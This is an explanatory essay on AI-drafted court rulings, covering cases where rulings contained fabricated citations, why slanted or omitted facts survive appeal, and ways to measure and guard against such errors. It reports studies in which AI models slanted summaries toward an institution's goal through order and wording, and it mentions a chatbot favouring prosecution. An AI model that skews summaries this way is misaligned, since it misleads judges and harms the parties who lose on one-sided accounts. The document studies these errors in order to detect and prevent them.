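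Mehmood and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot made judges' writing worse or more prejudiced. They collected about 4,000 opinions written before and after the rollout. GPT rated opinions by judges who had the chatbot slightly higher, and on a sample of opinions its preferences matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. They found little sign that gender or religious bias had changed.

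The judges chose which opinions to submit as part of their coursework and may have picked their best. The test also measured only language that favoured particular groups. It would not have shown whether JudgeGPT made rulings more favourable to landlords or to whichever party filed more documents, just as a standard test for racial bias would not have shown ChatGPT's preference for prosecution.

The fall in appeals is better evidence about errors that the losing side can see than about unnoticed slant. If JudgeGPT had often put invented cases into rulings, some losing parties would probably have noticed and appealed, and the rate might have risen. Someone who doesn't know that a summary left out her best evidence has no such reason to appeal. Such slant could therefore affect thousands of rulings without raising the appeal rate, and the rate could even fall if slanted drafts led to more convincing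 rulings.

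## What courts correct after a ruling is issued

Courts have withdrawn or overturned several rulings that contained fabrications, usually because the losing side pointed them out. Slant is harder to correct this way because appeals courts defer to trial judges on the facts, and a one-sided account may contain no false statement for the losing side to challenge. If nobody opposes the winning side, as in most debt cases, both kinds of error will probably stand.

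### A divorce order with two fake cases

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (June 2025), a woman appealed to the Georgia Court of Appeals after a trial judge refused to reopen her divorce. She said her husband had not properly notified her of it. The judge's order cited two non-existent cases, and the husband's lawyer appears to have written it for the judge to sign.

The wife pointed out the fake cases when she appealed. The husband's lawyer did not address this, and her brief cited 11 more authorities that did not exist or did not support her argument. The lawyer used one of them to ask for legal fees from the wife. The appeals court threw out the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

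The appeals judges suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI, but the lawyer had not admitted it. They also did not decide whether the wife was right about the divorce, so the case shows that a fabrication can undo a ruling, but not that the fabrication led to the wrong result.

### The CorMedix ruling

On 30 June 2025, the same day as the Georgia decision, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Investors had accused the company of misleading them while it sought approval for a treatment.

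The company's lawyers wrote to Neals on 22 July with a list of errors. Grassley (2025), a senator who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, later set them out in a letter to the judge. The ruling attributed two quotations to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited. It credited other quotations to court decisions that did not contain them, and it reported that courts had let lawsuits go ahead when they had dismissed them. The lawyers needed only to compare the ruling with its sources to find these errors, and their letter did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

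Neals withdrew the ruling the next day and issued a new one on 19 August, 50 days after the first. In a letter written for Grassley, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the school and his chambers. His court had then released an early draft by mistake, before the usual review.

The new ruling also denied dismissal, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors did not decide the outcome. The misreported cases all made it look more normal to let such a lawsuit proceed. One false quotation had a company executive saying that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", which would help investors who say the company misled them. A judge who has already ruled one way with the help of such material may find it hard to reconsider the case from scratch.

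Grassley complained that the new ruling did not mention the old one. Neals replied by quoting a footnote in the new ruling, where the court said it had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft. The footnote did not mention AI or the errors, so it gave later readers no reason to suspect either.

### Fifteen months in Mississippi

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The order also stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes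 because of the law.

The state's lawyers flagged the errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version backdated to 20 July and removed the original from the public docket, the court's list of documents in the case. The state asked him to restore the original so the appeals court would have a complete record, News From The States reported. He refused and called the errors "clerical".

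In an October letter to the federal courts' administrative office, also meant for Grassley, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile information from the docket, and that someone had then posted an early draft instead of a final one. He said he had removed the order so nobody would cite it, and that by "clerical" he had meant failures to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning.

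But the corrected order still contained a fake case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, even though the court had already learned that the original was full of inventions. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025, according to Robinson. People who correct a draft may fix only the errors that someone has pointed out to them.

Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law for longer. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. Judge Jerry Smith of that court asked a lawyer whether anyone could be confident that the inventions "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning" (Legal Tech Monitor, *5th Circuit Weighs Reassignment After Judge Used AI to Draft Ruling*, 2026). On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction and ordered that another judge take over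 the case. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues (Arrington, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, 2026).

This decision supports only limited conclusions. The fabrications were in the temporary order and its corrected version, and Wingate has acknowledged AI use only in the original. The court vacated the later injunction partly because Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. Nobody has established that AI helped to write that injunction, although Smith's opinion sarcastically suggests that the judge's "AI agent" might be to blame for the bad law. One of the three appeals judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which gave the result.

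The Fifth Circuit also did not decide whether the law is constitutional, so the new judge could block it again. If it does get blocked again, the original outcome was at least partly right, and the main harm was delay and lost trust.

### A correction that only removed the quotation marks

Errors about real cases can be harder to correct. The court's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes a mistake in a lawyer's brief. A judge's draft could easily contain the same mistake.

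The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false accounts of the law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the text with AI and had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version the next day. In that version, he removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements.

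The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the claim that people who run companies almost always have a personal financial stake in them. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such claim. The edit had replaced a fabricated quotation with a misstatement, which is harder to notice. The defendants had to write to the court again, and the plaintiffs' lawyer then insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

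The plaintiffs won the fee ruling in February even though the judge already knew about the errors. In November, the court ordered their lawyer to pay $2,500, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

This kind of error may be becoming more typical. In a separate opinion on AI mistakes in court filings, the Fifth Circuit observed that they now often involve false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

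### Why the losing side usually finds the error

In all four cases, the opposing party pointed out the errors. That is partly because errors that a judge's staff catch in time never become public. But opponents also have advantages that the staff lack, because they know the case, have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and know what their own side said. CorMedix's lawyers, for example, were well placed to recognise quotations that their clients had never given.

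The winner has much less reason than the loser to look for errors in a ruling. In CorMedix, the errors helped the investors, and in the Georgia case, the winning side seems to have written them. In *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a Volokh Conspiracy post on both judges' letters, a legal blogger advises anyone who loses a case to check the ruling for hallucinations, because that is cheaper than an appeal.

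The advice does not help someone who never reads the ruling. In the Los Angeles court that tested an AI assistant, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. If an AI draft in a case with no response contained an invented rule that made an old debt collectable, the debt buyer would have no reason to object, and the debtor might not learn of the judgment until money was taken from her wages. By then she might also have missed a deadline to challenge it.

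People who respond without a lawyer are somewhere in between. Reyes could search for *Tolland v. Brackwater Freight* online, but if she didn't find it, she might assume that was her own fault. She would more easily notice that the decision ignored her phone bill. For someone in her position, an omitted fact may be easier to spot than a fabricated case, which is the opposite of what is usually assumed about reviewers.

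The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, told Grassley that it does not systematically track cases in which judges act on suspected AI errors in filings, so it cannot provide an official count.

### Why slant is harder to appeal

When a losing party does notice the problem, her chances on appeal depend on the kind of error. American appeals courts generally decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge. If a ruling relies on a fake case, she can show that the case does not exist, and the appeals court can work out the real law. She may still lose, because courts often uphold a ruling if the error made no difference to the outcome.

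Appeals courts defer much more to trial judges on facts. They overturn a federal trial judge's finding only for "clear error", which means they must be firmly convinced the judge made a mistake. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court held that if the evidence allows two views, a judge who chooses one has not clearly erred. The same deference applies when the evidence consists of documents, even though the appeals judges could read them just as well.

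Courts follow different rules when they review benefits decisions like Reyes's, but they are also deferential. A court reviewing an agency's decision typically asks whether substantial evidence supports the finding, not whether the court would have reached the same finding itself. In Reyes's case, the supervisor's testimony might be enough to meet that standard.

Slant caused by wording and emphasis easily stays within these limits. Suppose the decision mentions the phone bill but introduces it with "although" and ends on the supervisor's doubt. Reyes can argue that the referee gave the bill too little weight, but reviewing courts usually decline to reweigh evidence. She cannot prove any sentence false, and she probably doesn't know that the emphasis came from an AI summary.

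She has a better chance if the decision leaves out the phone bill. Federal courts reviewing agency decisions have had to consider evidence on both sides since *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), and under *Anderson* a document can contradict a witness so plainly that no reasonable judge would believe the witness. The phone bill doesn't quite do that, since the supervisor could honestly have been unaware of the call, but it is specific evidence that a lawyer can show the court. A deferential court is therefore more likely to correct the omission of a decisive fact than a subtle slant in emphasis.

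For any type of error, the share of wrong outcomes that stand depends on three steps:

> share that stand = 1 − (share the loser notices × share of those she challenges × share of challenges that succeed)

Suppose, for illustration, that losers notice 80% of the wrong outcomes caused by fabrications, challenge 75% of those they notice, and succeed in 90% of the challenges. Then 46% of these outcomes stand. If the corresponding figures for slant are 40%, 50% and 15%, 97% stand, so a wrong outcome caused by slant is about twice as likely to survive. But if losers never see the ruling, they notice neither kind of error, and all the wrong outcomes stand. The difference between the two errors at this stage is therefore greatest in the best-defended cases.

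### Findings written by one side

Judges signed other people's drafts long before AI, and *Anderson* is the nearest precedent for how appeals courts might treat AI-written findings. A woman claimed that a city in North Carolina had refused her a job because of her sex. The trial judge decided in her favour and then asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. An appeals court thought the lawyer's role in drafting them called for closer scrutiny, and reversed the ruling.

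The Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court. It criticised judges who copy a party's findings word for word. But it held that even copied findings are the trial court's own, and that appeals courts can overturn them only for clear error. On that reasoning, a judge who signs a slanted AI draft could get the same deference as one who wrote every word.

The details of the case weaken that conclusion. The judge announced his decision before he asked for the draft, let the city respond to it, and did not simply copy what the lawyer had written. These steps gave the Supreme Court reason to believe that the findings reflected his own thinking. A referee who privately reads an AI summary before she decides has taken none of these steps.

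In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a Georgia death penalty case, the Supreme Court said it had not settled whether ordinary deference applies when a judge asks for a draft without telling the other side, when the other side has no chance to criticise the draft, or when the findings themselves suggest that the judge may not have read them. A private AI draft will usually resemble the first two situations, and Wingate's invented declarations look much like the third.

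A lawyer could therefore argue that courts should defer less to AI-drafted findings. The other side could reply that an AI system, unlike a party's lawyer, has no stake in the case. That is a reasonable ground for treating the two differently, but a weaker one if the system's draft favours whichever side filed more briefs, as Rodriguez suspected of Merlin. Reyes could make neither argument unless she knew there had been a draft.

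### Which safeguards would have helped

The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, just after the CorMedix and Mississippi errors became public. According to the Administrative Office's summary, judges and their staff should not delegate decisions to AI, should independently verify everything it produces and should consider whether to disclose its use. Under the guidance for England and Wales, revised in October 2025, judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue and should read the underlying documents. They generally do not have to disclose their preparatory work.

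These measures, and two that go beyond them, would catch different errors:

| Safeguard | Confident error | Omission and slant |
|---|---|---|
| Check every citation | Fabricated cases, and misstatements if the checker reads the case | Little |
| Disclose the use of AI | Only if someone then checks | Only if someone then checks |
| Do not delegate the decision | None directly | None directly |
| Read the underlying documents | Most errors about the facts | Both, if the judge reads enough |
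| Decide before reading a draft ruling | Limits its influence | Limits its influence, but not that of an earlier summary |
| Keep the AI drafts | Helps a later court trace it | Helps a later court detect it |

**Citation checks** have the clearest rationale, but the court cases are a poor test of them. Neals and Wingate both said that their chambers already used several levels of review, including citation-checking software, and that the faulty drafts had skipped it. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case from the legal database Westlaw. The printouts would probably have stopped *Cousins*, because a case that does not exist cannot be printed, but someone would have to read them to catch a misstatement like the one about *Perconti*.

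The Delaware case shows how a good policy can fail. Brinsa reports that the lawyer's firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who filed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, but he left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself.

Bans depend on people obeying them. Neals had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, though only verbally, and the intern's law school had banned it too. He has since put his rule in writing, which may help. But he also notes that ordinary research tools now have AI built in, which makes a complete ban hard to define or enforce.

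The narrower rule against delegating decisions might not have prevented either federal error. According to Wingate, the clerk used Perplexity to gather information and help with a first draft, which leaves the decision to the judge. A judge who relies on a one-sided summary can also comply with the rule.

Disclosure could help if it gives the parties something to check. A note that AI assisted with the ruling might lead Reyes to look up its citations, but it would not tell her what the summary omitted. If she received the summary before the decision, she could point out the missing phone bill. This would be closer to what the judge did in *Anderson*, when he let the city respond to the proposed findings. Labels alone did not make AI text less persuasive in the experiment on political messages, so there is little reason to expect them to protect the judge.

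Judges also have a reason not to disclose that they use AI. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit commented on a district judge, Rodriguez, who had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in his work on an election case. The court quoted a warning from Grassley that AI must not replace legal judgment (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026)). JetStream, a security company, countered that Rodriguez had run his experiment after finishing his own ruling. If even a careful test attracts public criticism, judges who use AI in riskier ways may be less willing to say so.

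Reading the documents is the only one of these measures that could reveal every kind of factual error before a ruling, but it takes up much of the time that a summary saves. In long cases, courts could instead require judges to read the evidence on each disputed point, though a slanted summary might hide that a point is in dispute.

Deciding first, as Rodriguez did, is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether it protects judges from slanted drafts. Judges might still change their minds as they edit.

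Keeping drafts can make an error possible to prove, though it does not prevent one. Wingate had removed his original order from public view, and the Fifth Circuit called itself "lucky" that Mississippi's lawyers had attached it to a later motion. Without that attachment, the appeals judges might have seen only the corrected version. The clerk's office had also kept a copy, but few people would have known to ask for it.

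Saved drafts could also help outsiders check a judge's or lawyer's explanation. Brinsa describes a Justice Department lawyer who blamed false quotations on a draft filed by mistake, but the department's investigators found that he had hidden his use of AI. Nothing suggests that Neals or Wingate did the same, but outsiders have had to take their accounts largely on trust.

The AI summary may be the only evidence of slant. If Reyes's lawyer could compare it with the record, she could show that the summary the referee read never mentioned the phone bill, instead of arguing that the referee gave the bill too little weight. Courts usually keep their internal drafts confidential so that judges can think freely, and many would resist handing them over. A court could limit disclosure to AI summaries of the evidence, which reveal much less about a judge's reasoning than a draft ruling does.

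## How to measure each error and compare the harm

Confident errors are fairly easy to count, but measuring slant takes several tests, each of which misses something. Even when a court knows both rates, which does more harm can change depending on how often reviewers miss each kind of error and how often a missed error changes the decision.

### Counting confident errors

For every citation, quotation and factual claim in a draft, the checker asks up to three questions:

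1. **Does the source exist?** Look up each case by name, court and year, and each witness or exhibit in the record.
2. **Does the quotation match?** Compare the quoted words with the source.
3. **Does the source support the claim?** Read the passage and answer "yes", "partly" or "no".

An invented case fails at question 1, an invented quotation fails at question 2, and a false account of a real case fails at question 3.

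Software can do most of the checking for the first two questions, but quotations are hard to match exactly because court filings are often scans with stray spaces and misread letters. The debt-case assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for the Los Angeles court therefore accepts near matches. A near match could hide a missing "not", so the software then replaces the AI model's version with words copied from the filing. Matching still can't detect a quotation taken out of context, and a writer can avoid the check by deleting the quotation marks, as the lawyer in the Delaware fee dispute did.

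People have to answer the third question, and they will sometimes disagree. Worledge and colleagues had three law students check every case and took the majority answer. The students agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50) on whether the filings proved the balance of a debt, even though that question is mostly factual. A court should expect no better agreement on whether a precedent supports a legal argument, so it should use at least two checkers and publish how often they agreed.

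The checker needs a fact sheet to verify a claim that something is missing from the record, such as "Reyes offered no evidence that she called".

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a court checks 300 drafts and finds no fabrications. The true rate could still be about 1%. Drug researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives their solution, the rule of three:

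> upper limit of the 95% confidence interval ≈ 3 ÷ number checked = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

The rule works because, if 1% of all drafts contained a fabrication, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing none. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 debt requests a year, so a 1% rate there would mean up to 300 drafts with a fabrication each year. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a court would need a random sample of 3,000 drafts with no fabrications.

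The calculation assumes that the checkers catch everything. If they find only 80% of fabrications, 300 drafts count as 240, and the limit rises to 1.25%. It also assumes that the drafts are a random sample from the system the court now uses, so the count should start again after a major model update.

The limit is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects nobody has seen look more common than they are. A court with 300 clean drafts may have an error rate far below 1%, but 300 drafts are too few to show it.

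### Coverage of each side's facts

The most useful test for slant compares how much of each side's case made it into the draft. Whoever makes the fact sheet notes which side each fact helps and gives it a weight of 3 if it could decide the case, 2 if it supports an important point and 1 if it is background. Then:

> coverage of a side = weight of its facts in the draft ÷ weight of all its facts in the record
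>
> coverage gap = one side's coverage − the other side's coverage

Here is the test on the slanted summary of Reyes's appeal:

| Fact | Helps | Weight | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years at the warehouse | Reyes | 1 | Yes |
| Policy on absences | Warehouse | 2 | Yes |
| Her signature on the policy | Warehouse | 1 | Yes |
| March absence and warning | Warehouse | 2 | Yes |
| Missed shift on 14 May | Warehouse | 3 | Yes |
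| Supervisor's testimony | Warehouse | 3 | Yes, but firmer |
| Phone bill | Reyes | 3 | No |
| Hospital form | Reyes | 3 | No |
| Dismissal on 16 May | Neither | 1 | Yes |
| Refusal of benefits | Neither | 1 | Yes |

The draft includes eight of the ten facts, but it covers 11 of 11 points for the warehouse (100%) and only 1 of 7 for Reyes (14%), a gap of 86 percentage points. The neutral summary covers both sides fully, so it has no gap. The version with the invented *Tolland* case also has no gap, so a court can't use this test instead of checking citations.

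The gap can also understate the harm of a single decisive omission. Reyes has to show both that she gave notice and that she had a good reason, so she could lose the appeal if the draft omits either document. A draft that left out only the phone bill would have a gap of 43 points, half as large, but do much the same damage. A court should therefore report the gap and also list every missing fact that has a weight of 3.

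The weights need written rules. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of medical facts without written rules, the models agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though this was for a different pair of models and a larger set of facts.

A court with thousands of drafts could have an AI model apply the test and then correct its results with a sample that experts check, as Pastorino and Moosavi did for news summaries. The sample has to include drafts the model did not flag. If the model were as reliable as theirs and flagged 10% of drafts as slanted, experts would find slant in about 16% of the rest, and the corrected rate for all drafts would be 22.5%.

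### What coverage misses

A draft can include every fact and still favour one side. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested 12 AI model set-ups on 160 invented decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. The models summarised the facts once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up.

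The goal hardly affected coverage. Summaries written for an institution still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, so nearly all of them would have passed a coverage test. But they put favourable facts before unfavourable ones more often, by about 11 percentage points on average, and every model's wording shifted towards the goal.

A court can use the same fact sheet to measure order and emphasis. For order, take every pair made up of one fact from each side and count how often Reyes's fact comes first. For emphasis, count the words the draft spends on each side's facts:

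> emphasis = (words on Reyes's facts − words on the warehouse's) ÷ words on both

The result ranges from −1 to 1. A fair draft can score above or below 0 because one side may have more to explain, so Giannouris and colleagues compared each summary with the same model's neutral version instead of with 0.

Most models showed almost no distortion in the legal scenarios, which is encouraging. But those scenarios gave the model only six short facts, so it had little reason to omit any. The result may not hold for a 5,000-page transcript, where a model has to omit nearly everything.

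Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, ran an unweighted coverage test on real cases. Two AI models summarised 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions as if for a judge, for a lawyer on one side, or for nobody in particular. In criminal cases, the summaries for defence lawyers had only 1 to 4 percentage points higher coverage of facts that helped the defence than of facts that hurt it. Yet legally trained readers who judged a small sample found that all of one model's defence summaries favoured the defence. This slant isn't surprising, because the prompt had asked for arguments supporting the client, but the readers must have been responding largely to something other than which facts were included. The coverage figures alone would have suggested that the summaries were nearly balanced.

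### Lost hedges and attributions

A draft can also keep a fact but drop the words that showed how doubtful it was. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, describes a free tool that looks for such losses. Kwon built it to check what AI assistants store in their memory, where "someone said Alice was promoted" can turn into a plain statement that Alice is now an administrator. The tool matches each sentence of the new text to the closest sentence in the source and runs seven checks, mostly with word lists. Kwon tested four of the lists on sentences in which experts had marked the relevant words:

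| Check | The loss it looks for | Marked sentences that the word list found |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The source denied something and the new text asserts it | 94% |
| Condition | An "if" has disappeared | 67% |
| Hedge | The source was unsure and the new text is certain | 66% |
| Attribution | Who said it has disappeared | 49% |
| Time | The date or period has disappeared | Not tested |
| Inputs | A conclusion remains without the figures behind it | Not tested |
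| Totals | A total no longer adds up from what is left | Not tested |

English has a few common ways of saying "not" but many ways of saying "I'm not sure" or "someone told me". Kwon added 40 terms to catch a set of unusual phrasings, which raised the catch rate on that set from 25% to 92%. The catch rate was 14% on new examples that Kwon wrote afterwards.

An AI model handles open-ended wording better than a word list does. On a smaller sample, replacing the list with a model that answered one question about each sentence raised the share of hedges found by 17 percentage points and the share of attributions by 15, with about as few false alarms. In the released tool, however, the model can only withdraw flags, so it reduces false alarms but doesn't find more losses. When Kwon let it add flags to real memory entries, it added three, and all of them were wrong.

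Kwon also tested the seemingly simpler method of asking a chatbot whether a draft is misleading, using two Claude models on 44 real memory entries. The models caught 30% and 50% of the entries that Kwon considered misleading, compared with 95% for the tool, often because they stopped checking once they found that the main fact had survived. On deliberately unusual phrasings, the smaller Claude model outperformed the tool, 92% to 58%, so a court might want to use both.

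In Reyes's case, the slanted summary drops the supervisor's hedge ("did not think") and the attribution ("testified"). But the neutral summary also leaves out "testified", so an attribution check could flag it too. When Kwon ran the tool on real memory entries, about one flag in four was a false alarm. The rate could be higher for court summaries, which often leave out who said something when nobody disputes it.

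The tool also doesn't record which side a lost hedge helps. To find out, a court has to use the labels on the fact sheet and count the lost hedges for each side. The tool can't detect a hedge that disappeared because the whole fact did, so the coverage test has to catch omissions such as the phone bill.

### Swapping the parties

A swap test changes one detail that shouldn't matter, has the AI system write the summary again, and compares the two versions. The steps are:

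1. Change the detail everywhere it appears in the record, and nothing else.
2. Send each version to the model separately, so that it can't compare them. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) does this with real court documents.
3. Repeat each version several times. Liu used ten runs, which is a reasonable minimum.
4. Calculate the coverage gap, emphasis and lost hedges for every summary.
5. Check whether summaries of different versions differ more than repeated summaries of the same one.

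Without the last step, a court could mistake ordinary variation between runs for bias.

A court also can't show there is no bias just by failing to find any, since a small test will miss almost anything. It can instead use an equivalence test, which means setting a tolerable difference in advance and checking whether the data rule out anything larger. Worledge and colleagues did this by swapping defendants' names in 155 debt cases, and could rule out differences of more than two percentage points in their assistant's accuracy.

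A court can easily swap the parties' names but not their roles, because Reyes can't dismiss the warehouse. It can still swap things that come with a role, such as whose brief the model reads first or how many briefs each side filed. Swapping the number of briefs would test Rodriguez's suspicion that Merlin used the plaintiffs' legal standard because they had filed more.

The test detects only slant that depends on the swapped detail. If a tool favours every employer, changing Reyes's name to Daniel Reed will make no difference, so the tool will pass.

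### Deciding from the record or from the draft

The most direct test is to see what people decide. Take a set of closed cases and randomly assign similar people, such as referees with the same experience, to read either the full record or only the draft. For each case:

> shift = share ruling for the worker after the draft − share ruling for the worker after the record

The average shift measures the slant that the drafts share. Slants in opposite directions cancel out in this average, so it helps to also average the sizes of the shifts, ignoring direction. This second average needs a correction for chance, because with 50 readers per version and evenly balanced cases, it would be about 8 percentage points even if both groups had read the same document.

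This test can detect any kind of slant, including kinds nobody thought to list, but it can't show which sentence was responsible. It would also detect an invented case, so the drafts need a citation check first.

Decisions made from the full record are also an imperfect standard. Someone with an afternoon to read thousands of pages may overlook an important phone bill that a good draft would have pointed out. In that case, the draft would improve the decision. Researchers could address this by choosing cases in which a panel with plenty of time has already agreed on the answer. But the panel would rarely agree on close cases, which are the ones slant is most likely to change.

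### Who decides what is neutral?

Measuring slant requires someone to judge which facts help which side and how much each matters, and experts often disagree. When three legally trained readers judged whom the Swiss summaries favoured, their agreement was moderate in criminal cases (kappa 0.47) and only fair in private disputes (0.28).

AI models also disagreed. For private cases summarised with no particular reader in mind, GPT-4o's labels gave a gap of 3 percentage points in the plaintiff's favour, while DeepSeek's gave a gap of 4 points against the plaintiff. A court that relied on only one of them could have reported a slant in either direction, depending on which it chose.

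The company that sells a drafting tool shouldn't set the standard for it alone. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this problem for people who oversee AI systems under European Union law. If the seller of a hiring system uses its own definition of fairness, it isn't clear whether the customer's overseer has to accept it.

In a lawsuit, each side can list and grade the facts it relies on, and a court officer can merge the lists before anyone sees a draft. The court then calculates the gap with each side's weights. If the warehouse graded both the phone bill and the hospital form as background, the slanted summary would still cover only a third of Reyes's case. A gap that remains under the other side's weights is hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion. If the answer changes with the weights, the court should report both results. People without lawyers would need help with their lists,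 since they may not know which facts matter.

### Scoring reviewers and checkers

A fair score for a reviewer has to count both the flawed drafts she catches and the good drafts she wrongly flags. *Signal detection theory* uses both counts to measure separately how well she can tell flawed drafts from good ones and how readily she flags a draft. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI output for mistakes and unfairness. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that two AI tools can leave their users equally accurate overall while changing how much evidence those users want before acting.

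The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of flawed drafts that get a flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good drafts that get one. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

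Here are the scores for three of the omission checkers that Fox and colleagues tested:

| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 36.9% | 6.2% | −0.33 | −1.54 | 1.2 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | −0.69 | −1.93 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary yes/no checker, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | −0.19 | −0.46 | 0.3 |

The yes/no checker has the highest hit rate but is by far the worst at telling drafts apart. The single request catches 50% more omissions than the pipeline, mostly because it raises flags more readily.

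How readily a reviewer should raise them depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), from an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills, gives a rule that simplifies to this:

> flag a draft if the warning signs are at least β times as likely in a flawed draft as in a good one
>
> β = (good drafts ÷ flawed drafts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

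Suppose a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If one draft in ten is flawed, β is 1, and the reviewer should flag a draft whenever the signs point even slightly to an error. If only one in fifty is flawed, β rises to 5.4, so the reviewer should require stronger signs. A reviewer who grows less suspicious as errors become rarer therefore isn't necessarily being lazy. Reviewers should still search for citations, because a case that appears in no database is strong evidence of an error even when fabrications are rare.

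A single d′ can mislead because the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. When Fox and colleagues had the pipeline also flag less important omissions, it caught 59.0% of the flawed notes at a false-alarm rate of 35.7%, and its d′ fell to 0.6. Small samples also make d′ uncertain. The pipeline's 2.7% false-alarm rate comes from 3 of 112 clean notes, and the uncertainty in that rate alone means its d′ could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.7. If a reviewer raises no false alarms, z is infinite. A common fix is to add half a false alarm to the count and one draft to the total, so 0 out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51.

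### Putting numbers into the harm chain

The numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured all four factors for either error in any court. They show how the harm chain turns rates into wrong outcomes per 1,000 drafts:

| Step | Confident error | Drafts left | Slant | Drafts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft contains the error | 2% | 20 | 15% | 150 |
| The reviewer misses it | 20% | 4 | 70% | 105 |
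| It changes the outcome | 25% | 1 | 3% | 3.15 |
| The wrong outcome stands | 50% | **0.5** | 90% | **2.8** |

On these figures, slant does more than five times as much harm, even though a missed confident error is eight times as likely to change the result.

Now change two of the numbers. Let reviewers miss 70% of confident errors, roughly as Biro's physicians did, and let slant change 1% of outcomes instead of 3%:

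| Step | Confident error | Drafts left | Slant | Drafts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft contains the error | 2% | 20 | 15% | 150 |
| The reviewer misses it | 70% | 14 | 70% | 105 |
| It changes the outcome | 25% | 3.5 | 1% | 1.05 |
| The wrong outcome stands | 50% | **1.75** | 90% | **0.95** |

With both changes, confident error does almost twice as much harm as slant. Either change alone leaves slant ahead, by 2.8 to 1.75 with careless reviewers and the original 3%, and by 0.95 to 0.5 with careful reviewers and the lower 1%. So someone who thinks confident error is worse must believe both that reviewers miss most of it and that slant rarely matters, or disagree with one of the other numbers.

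The 3% and 1% are close to the rough estimates from experiments on judges and on political opinions, so the evidence doesn't yet show which is right. An average like 3% could also arise in very different ways. Wording might nudge a few close cases, or 5% of slanted drafts might leave out a decisive fact and 60% of those change the result. In the second situation, a court could prevent most of the harm by checking for missing decisive facts, without worrying much about tone.

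### An experiment to settle the dispute

The best way to replace the invented numbers is to give decision-makers drafts with known flaws and see what they decide. Researchers would start with closed cases that could reasonably go either way, make a fact sheet for each, and prepare four drafts:

- **Clean:** accurate, complete and balanced.
- **Fabricated:** the clean draft plus one invented authority.
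- **Omitting:** the clean draft without one critical fact.
- **Slanted:** every fact present and no false statement, but with order, emphasis and certainty that favour one side.

The researchers then randomly assign referees or judges to the drafts, giving them one-click access to the full record and about as much time as they would have at work. Nobody sees the same case twice. The researchers log which pages people open, what they edit and what they flag. They don't mention the planted flaws until afterwards, since a warning would make people check more than usual.

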